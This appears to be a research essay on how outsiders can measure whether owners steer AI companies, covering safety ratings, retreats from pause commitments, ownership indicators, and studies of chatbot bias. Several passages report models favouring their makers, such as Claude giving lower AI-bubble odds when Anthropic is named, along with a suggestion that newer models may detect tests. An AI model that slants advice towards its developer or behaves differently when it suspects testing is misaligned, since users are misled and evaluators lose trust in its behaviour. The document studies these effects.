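| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 | Both times |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 | Both times |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 | Both times |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | Summer only |
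| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 | Both times |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 | Neither time |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | Winter only |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 | Neither time |

Musk controlled xAI and Zuckerberg controlled Meta throughout. xAI started slightly ahead and ended with half of Meta's score, so founder control alone can't explain either company's score, but how each founder used that control might. The reviewers noticed that Meta took the risks of advanced AI more seriously after a change in its leadership, and a founder in control can order or allow such a change.

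The survey explains some of the difference. Meta began answering it just as xAI stopped, and 16 of the 35 questions are about whistleblower protection, which counts towards governance. Judging by the letter grades, governance and information sharing account for roughly three quarters of xAI's fall and most of Meta's net gain. The institute reused xAI's earlier answers about whistleblowers, which reduced the effect of its failure to respond.

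Grok's image scandal happened between the two editions, but xAI already had an F for current harms in Winter 2025, so that grade couldn't fall further.

The editions also aren't fully comparable. The Future of Life Institute used 35 indicators and eight reviewers in Winter 2025. It then added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and the panel changed slightly. DeepSeek answered neither survey, yet its score fell even more than xAI's. A score can therefore fall by half a point without a change of controller or a new refusal to cooperate. Such a fall might come partly from stricter grading of companies that publish little.

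### The retreat from promises to pause

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. This comparison is more useful than the scores because it concerns what the companies did under pressure.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's revised rules depend partly on what competitors do. Google DeepMind in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its safety framework. Meta also retreated from its commitments, though the reviewers gave less detail.

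Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all weakened their safety promises. Mission bodies did not prevent this at Anthropic and OpenAI, and founders did not use their freedom from shareholders to prevent it at Google and Meta. Competition is the most obvious pressure that all four companies shared, and some of them wrote it into the new conditions on their promises.

However, the four retreats aren't independent evidence, because each company could point to the others' weaker rules as a reason to loosen its own. One early retreat may have led to the rest. The reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had damaged safety frameworks across the industry.

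xAI isn't on the list, but it had little to weaken, because its framework never tied its danger thresholds to release decisions. A simple count of broken promises would make the company with the least binding rules look like the most reliable.

By June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. But all three made this conditional on several leading companies, including Chinese ones, stopping at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. A single careless competitor could therefore keep the others from pausing, whoever controls them.

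The reviewers also looked at who could stop a release inside each company. OpenAI's leaders can override its internal Safety Advisory Group, although the nonprofit's safety committee can halt a release. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear whether any internal body could stop a release without the executives' agreement. Meta's framework gives its board no power over release decisions, and xAI's doesn't specify who makes them.

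The lack of an independent decision-maker in a safety framework matters most at xAI and Meta. Nobody can outvote their founders, so without one the founders make the final decision.

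## Which outside indicators could show that an owner is steering a company?

A company's safety rating can fall because reviewers grade more strictly or because the company stops answering a survey, so it is a poor guide to what the owner has done. Some other measures track the owner's actions more closely. An *external indicator* is something that people can measure without the company's cooperation and that bears on an owner's influence or its results. A good one meets four requirements:

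- Outsiders can see it, ideally in a dated record.
- The company can't easily fake it. Publishing a reassuring policy costs nothing, but a false ownership table in a securities filing can lead to a fraud case.
- It changes when the owner acts.
- It separates the owner's acts from pressures that every company feels, such as a new government or a rival's product.

No single measure does well on all four. The control gap is public and hard to fake, but it doesn't change when the owner gives an order. A chatbot's answers can change within hours of an order, but they also change for many other reasons.

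### Indicators of power

| Indicator | Source | Calculation | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control gap | Ownership table in the proxy statement or listing document | Share of votes minus economic stake | Some tables omit non-voting shares, as Alphabet's does |
| Who can remove the chief executive | Charter and bylaws | The smallest group whose agreement is enough | Staff or suppliers may be able to reverse the decision, as at OpenAI in 2023 |
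| Directors' ties to the controller | Directors' biographies and disclosed deals, including those at the controller's other companies | Directors with a tie, divided by all directors | Friendships leave no record, and a director with ties may still object |
| Time limits on special votes | Charter | Years until the extra votes end, or the event that ends them | The event may never happen |

For the chief executive's removal, outsiders should also record whether a controller could then vote out the directors responsible.

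Directors' ties to the controller need to be counted separately because a company's "independent" label mostly concerns ties to the company itself. A director who has invested in the controller's other businesses can still qualify as independent.

How long founders can keep special control varies widely. SpaceX's Class B voting rights have no fixed end date, while Anthropic's founders lose their special share if too few of them remain.

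All four measures change rarely, so researchers can compare a company's behaviour before and after each change. For example, Anthropic's founders gained most of the general votes in November 2026. But Anthropic also gained public shareholders that month, so either event could explain a later change in its behaviour.

### Indicators of use

**The owner's reach.** Researchers can ask volunteers to record their algorithmic and time-ordered feeds at the same moment, then count how many people see the owner's posts in each. The algorithm shows people fewer different accounts, so the count needs an adjustment:

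relative reach = (owner's audience in algorithmic feeds ÷ audience in time-ordered feeds) ÷ (the same ratio for all accounts).

In the February 2023 recordings that Efstratiou and colleagues used, Musk's audience rose from 94 people to 179, a ratio of 1.9. Across all accounts, the number of links between a participant and an account they saw fell from about 31,900 to 17,700, a ratio of 0.55. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives Musk's relative reach, about 3.4.

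The owner's account could get a high figure just because it is popular, so it helps to compare it with similarly popular accounts and to repeat the measurement after the owner complains about low views. Researchers should also give less weight to posts lower in the feed, because few people scroll to the end. Ye and colleagues used a formula in which the 58th post in a feed of 500 counts about half as much as the first.

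xAI's published prompts and archived copies of companies' policies show when the wording changed, and owners' posts are dated. An outsider can therefore count how many of an owner's complaints were followed by a matching change within, say, seven days, and should then do the same for randomly chosen dates. This comparison is needed because if a company edits its prompt every week, almost every complaint will come shortly before an edit.

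The count should also include changes that go against the owner's wishes. The Decoder reported that Grok's answer on the number of genders changed from potentially infinite on July 8, 2025 to two by July 11. But xAI also instructed Grok that month not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI, The Decoder (2025) reported. This indicator also penalises companies that publish their prompts, because outsiders can't count changes at companies that don't.

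**Votes of other shareholders.** Listed American companies report the results of each shareholder vote. The calculation removes the controller's votes:

support among others = (votes in favour − controller's votes in favour) ÷ (all votes cast − controller's votes cast).

Outsiders usually have to assume how the controller voted. High support among other shareholders, such as the 85% who wanted one vote per share at Meta, shows that the controller overrode them, but not that the controller was wrong. At SpaceX, there may be no votes on shareholder proposals.

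One indicator is how often a company's chatbot agrees with the owner. Researchers can collect the owner's public opinions, ask the chatbot about each subject and calculate the rate of agreement. A single measurement means little, because many of the owner's opinions may be common ones. A change in the rate over time is more informative if rival chatbots don't show the same change.

### Indicators of result

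| Indicator | Source | Calculation | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Court records, regulators and press reports | Serious incidents per 100 million users | People report more problems with famous products |
| Broken commitments | Archived safety frameworks | Promises weakened or missed, divided by promises made | A company that promised little has little to break |
| Testing before release | Release dates, safety reports and testers' accounts | Days from testers' first access to release | Automated tests can do more in less time |
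| Departures of safety staff | Public profiles, resignation posts and press reports | Departure rate of safety staff minus that of other staff | Teams may be tiny, and rivals may simply offer more money |
| Whistleblower reports | Court records, regulators and press reports | Reports that a document or second witness supports | Silence may mean that staff are afraid |

Small teams make departure rates especially hard to interpret. For most of 2025, xAI's team was so small that one resignation would have meant a departure rate of at least 33%.

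Whistleblower reports can rise when a company becomes safer, if it starts to protect people who speak up. Lawsuits also reveal more about some companies than others, so a simple count would make Google look better than it should compared with Meta.

None of these results shows that the owner was the cause. A company could shorten its testing period because the owner or a hired manager decided to, or because a rival launched a product. The case for the owner's influence is stronger if the owner demanded a faster release, the company then shortened its tests, and rivals kept theirs the same.

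### A worked example

In a hypothetical test, researchers list 100 opinions that an owner has stated in public. They ask the owner's chatbot and a group of rival chatbots about the subject of each opinion, before and after the owner's company updates its chatbot.

| | Agreement before | Agreement after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's chatbot | 40% | 60% | +20 points |
| Rival chatbots | 42% | 45% | +3 points |

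excess = (60 − 40) − (45 − 42) = 17 percentage points.

The rivals' 3 points estimate what would have happened anyway, perhaps because all the companies trained on newer text. The remaining 17 points are specific to the owner's chatbot, but the owner may not have caused them.

Chance could explain these results. If each percentage comes from 100 independent answers, the margin of error on the excess is about 19 points either way, which is larger than the excess. With 500 answers, it would be about 9 points. Asking the same questions both times usually reduces the error further.

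The chatbot may also have moved towards a political party rather than towards its owner. A company might shift its chatbot this way to please customers or a new government, and the chatbot would then agree more with a conservative owner even if nobody had looked at the owner's opinions. Subjects on which the owner disagrees with political allies help to distinguish these explanations. Musk, for example, called President Trump's tax and spending cuts a "disgusting abomination" (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). If Grok had moved towards Musk on that subject as well, a general shift towards Trump's party would be a less likely explanation.

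As a chatbot becomes more accurate, it will agree with the owner more often on questions where the owner is right, so researchers should score factual questions separately. They should also record refusals, because if a chatbot used to decline 30 of the questions and now answers them, its agreement can rise even if its other answers stay the same. A chatbot that searches the web may also find the owner's posts by itself, as Grok 4 did.

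A match between the changed answers and the owner's recent complaints could strengthen the case. Suppose the owner had complained about 20 of the 100 answers just before the update. If agreement with the owner rose mainly on those 20 subjects, the owner's influence would be much more likely than if agreement rose evenly across all 100. Researchers need to choose the opinions before they see the new answers, or they could pick the ones that happened to change.

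### Do chatbots favour the companies that made them?

*Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) reports the most direct test. The researchers collected 206 news stories, each reflecting badly on one of seven AI companies, then asked 21 models from those companies to discuss the stories, using 25 different requests. Other AI models scored how favourable each answer was. Finke and Casper publicly registered their method before running the test.

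The researchers compared how a company's models discussed its own bad news with how they discussed other companies' bad news, and adjusted for how other companies' models discussed the same stories. A model therefore doesn't count as biased just because it is positive about everything or because its own company's bad news is mild. A score of 0 means equal treatment, and a score of 1 would mean that a model was entirely favourable about its own company and entirely unfavourable about the others.

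| Company | Bias towards itself | Form of control |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | +0.148 | One founder |
| DeepSeek | +0.082 | One founder |
| Anthropic | +0.047 | Mission body |
| OpenAI | +0.036 | Mission body |
| Alibaba | +0.004 | Partnership of senior managers |
| Meta | −0.003 | One founder |
| Google | −0.011 | Two founders, if they agree |

The first four results are very unlikely to be due to chance, while the other three are consistent with no bias. xAI's models were about four times as biased as OpenAI's. Finke and Casper showed Grok 4.3 a blog post about Grok consulting Musk's opinions and asked how they should change their behaviour towards xAI. It replied that no changes were needed.

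The pattern doesn't follow founder control closely. The four founder-controlled companies average 0.054 and the other three average 0.029, but without xAI the founder-controlled average falls to 0.023. Meta's models showed no bias, even though Zuckerberg holds most of the company's votes.

The study measures loyalty to a company rather than to its owner, and Finke and Casper can't tell what caused it. A developer may have trained its models to protect its reputation, or caused the bias by accident, perhaps by training them on text written by its employees. The models may also have developed the bias without anyone training them towards it. Finke and Casper point out that Anthropic's published principles tell Claude to be cautious about harming Anthropic's reputation, although that passage concerns harm from Claude's own actions rather than from news stories.

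At all four companies whose models had a clear bias, the newest model showed the least. Newer models may be less biased, or they may be better at detecting a test. At least 23 answers from two Claude models suggested that the situation might be a test or that the documents might be fabricated.

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) looked for bias in AI models' everyday advice. In one test, a user who was thinking of investing in an AI company asked how likely the "AI bubble" was to pop within five years. Claude models gave a lower probability when the user named Anthropic than when the user named another company. GPT models showed no bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google.

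In another test, a user with an interesting job was offered a duller one with better pay, and asked for research on whether interesting work matters. Claude Fable 5 cited a well-known paper arguing that employees can reshape a dull job in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in only 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. It mentioned a possible conflict of interest in 55% of its answers about an Anthropic offer, while most other models almost never mentioned one.

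Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude, which makes Claude look worse relative to its rivals, so their results shouldn't be used to rank companies. OpenAI's models were slightly biased in Finke and Casper's test but neutral in these two, so a company can look neutral on one test and biased on another.

### A bias that needs no order

A chatbot may favour its maker simply because it knows who made it. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) ran 72 experiments with about 41,000 queries. In some, they gave a model a list of good and bad words and asked it to pair each word with one of two company names.

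They also told the model in its system prompt which chatbot it was, sometimes falsely. When they told GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT, 98% of its choices favoured OpenAI over Google. When they told it that it was Google's chatbot, only 10% did. Models told they were "Kingo", a fictitious chatbot, favoured the fictitious company that had supposedly made it.

The effect on chief executives was weaker. GPT-4o favoured OpenAI's Altman over Google's Pichai in 38% of its choices when told that it was ChatGPT, and in 9% when told that it was Google's chatbot, so it chose Pichai more often in both cases.

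A chatbot could speak well of its company even if the owner never interferes. In experiments on ChatGPT's website, GPT-4o strongly favored its own name over its rivals' names. The preference vanished through the paid API for developers, where no system prompt identified the model. Researchers should therefore test the version that ordinary people use.

### Did Grok change between releases?

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) used the same scripted conversations about abortion to test Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July. Each imaginary user revealed a political identity through small talk before asking for Grok's position. An AI judge scored the answers from 0 (most opposed to abortion) to 10 (most supportive).

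When Grok 3 took a position, its answers shifted toward the user's politics, averaging 9.2 with strongly liberal users and 1.9 with moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3 stopped agreeing with strongly liberal users, with scores between 3.9 and 4.7, but still agreed with strongly conservative users, with an average score of 0.8.

The overall average shows little of this change. Grok often declined to take a position, and if each refusal counts as 5, the two releases average 5.1 and 4.7. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that Musk has shared research suggesting that Grok is closer to the political centre than its rivals. An average near the centre can support that claim even if the chatbot treats liberal and conservative users very differently.

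Timoneda thinks the change fits Musk's public statements but can't say whether xAI intended it. He tested five other companies' systems only once, in the main study, so we can't estimate how much rivals changed over the same months. His study therefore provides the first row of the table in the worked example but not the second.

A broader study, *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), compared assessments of political figures by models from different parts of the world. It found that these assessments seem to match the worldview of each model's creators. But "creators" includes staff as well as the owner, and local laws and the language of the training text may also affect the assessments.

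None of these studies scored a chatbot against a list of its owner's opinions. They show that such a test is feasible, but that a careless tester could mistake a chatbot's ordinary bias in favor of a company, or its response to the user's politics, for the owner's influence.

### Who can get the data?

Anyone can question a chatbot, but studying a platform requires much more data. In early 2023 X announced that it would end free access to the data feed researchers had relied on. That March, *Wired* reported that the smallest package for large users, covering 50 million posts a month, would cost $42,000 a month. Few university projects can afford that, and X's terms also banned *scraping*, or using software to copy public posts.

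The strictest rules in the EU's Digital Services Act cover platforms and search engines that about 10% of the EU's population visits each month (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). These companies must give some researchers access to data, explain their algorithms to regulators and pay for independent audits. They must also offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. If that feed is chronological, it provides the baseline needed to measure an owner's reach.

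On December 5, 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision that a company had broken the Digital Services Act. The Commission found that X's paid blue ticks deceived users, its advertising archive was inadequate, and its scraping ban and application process obstructed research, according to Pingen's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*. X's restrictions on public data accounted for €40 million of the fine, Eunews reported. X had 90 working days to fix its advertising archive and researchers' access, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*.

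On July 16, 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan for doing so. X promised to give eligible researchers free access to public data, process their applications faster and stop forbidding them to scrape, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). A board of national regulators had called the plan insufficient in June, mainly because of its weak audit, and the Commission told X to take account of several further points. X has until mid-January 2027 to carry out the plan and must then submit an outside audit.

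X has also asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X's case, and the Commission replied that it was ready to defend the fine (Cook and Chan; AFP, *EU says ‘ready to defend’ X fine*, 2026). US government support for X in court makes it harder for the EU to enforce access, so politics may affect how much outsiders can learn about an owner.

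Even full compliance with the Act would leave gaps in what researchers can see. The Act supports research into risks within the EU, so it may not help someone studying American voters. Public posts also don't reveal which posts the algorithm showed each person. According to Stieffatre, researchers who want platforms' internal data must go through a national regulator, which decides the technical and legal arrangements for access.

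The Act has begun to cover chatbots too. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines, Peers notes, so researchers may eventually be able to request data about its answers. *@GrokSet* (2026) collects public exchanges with Grok on X, including one in which a user asked why Musk was helping to silence Turkey's opposition. The collection covers only questions people chose to ask in public, so a change in the users could be mistaken for a change in Grok.

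### What outsiders could collect now

Five records would be cheap enough for a university group or a newspaper to keep, and none needs a company's permission:

- **Chatbot answers, every month.** Ask Grok and at least three rivals the same 500 questions about their owners' or chief executives' stated opinions. Use the public apps, vary the user's apparent politics, and save every answer and refusal.
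- **Prompts and policies, every day.** Save copies of published system prompts and safety frameworks alongside the owner's dated remarks about the product.
- **Paired feeds, every quarter.** Pay several hundred volunteers to record their algorithmic and time-ordered feeds for two weeks, and calculate the owner's relative reach.
- **Votes and shares, every year.** Calculate the control gap and other shareholders' support for each proposal, and note any change in who can remove the chief executive.
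- **Release dates, for every major model.** Record when outside testers got access, when the company released the model and when it published its safety report.

The chatbot answers are the most urgent to save, because companies withdraw old models. Timoneda could compare the two versions of Grok only because he had saved his conversations from February. By the time he published the comparison, nobody could ask Grok 3 new questions.
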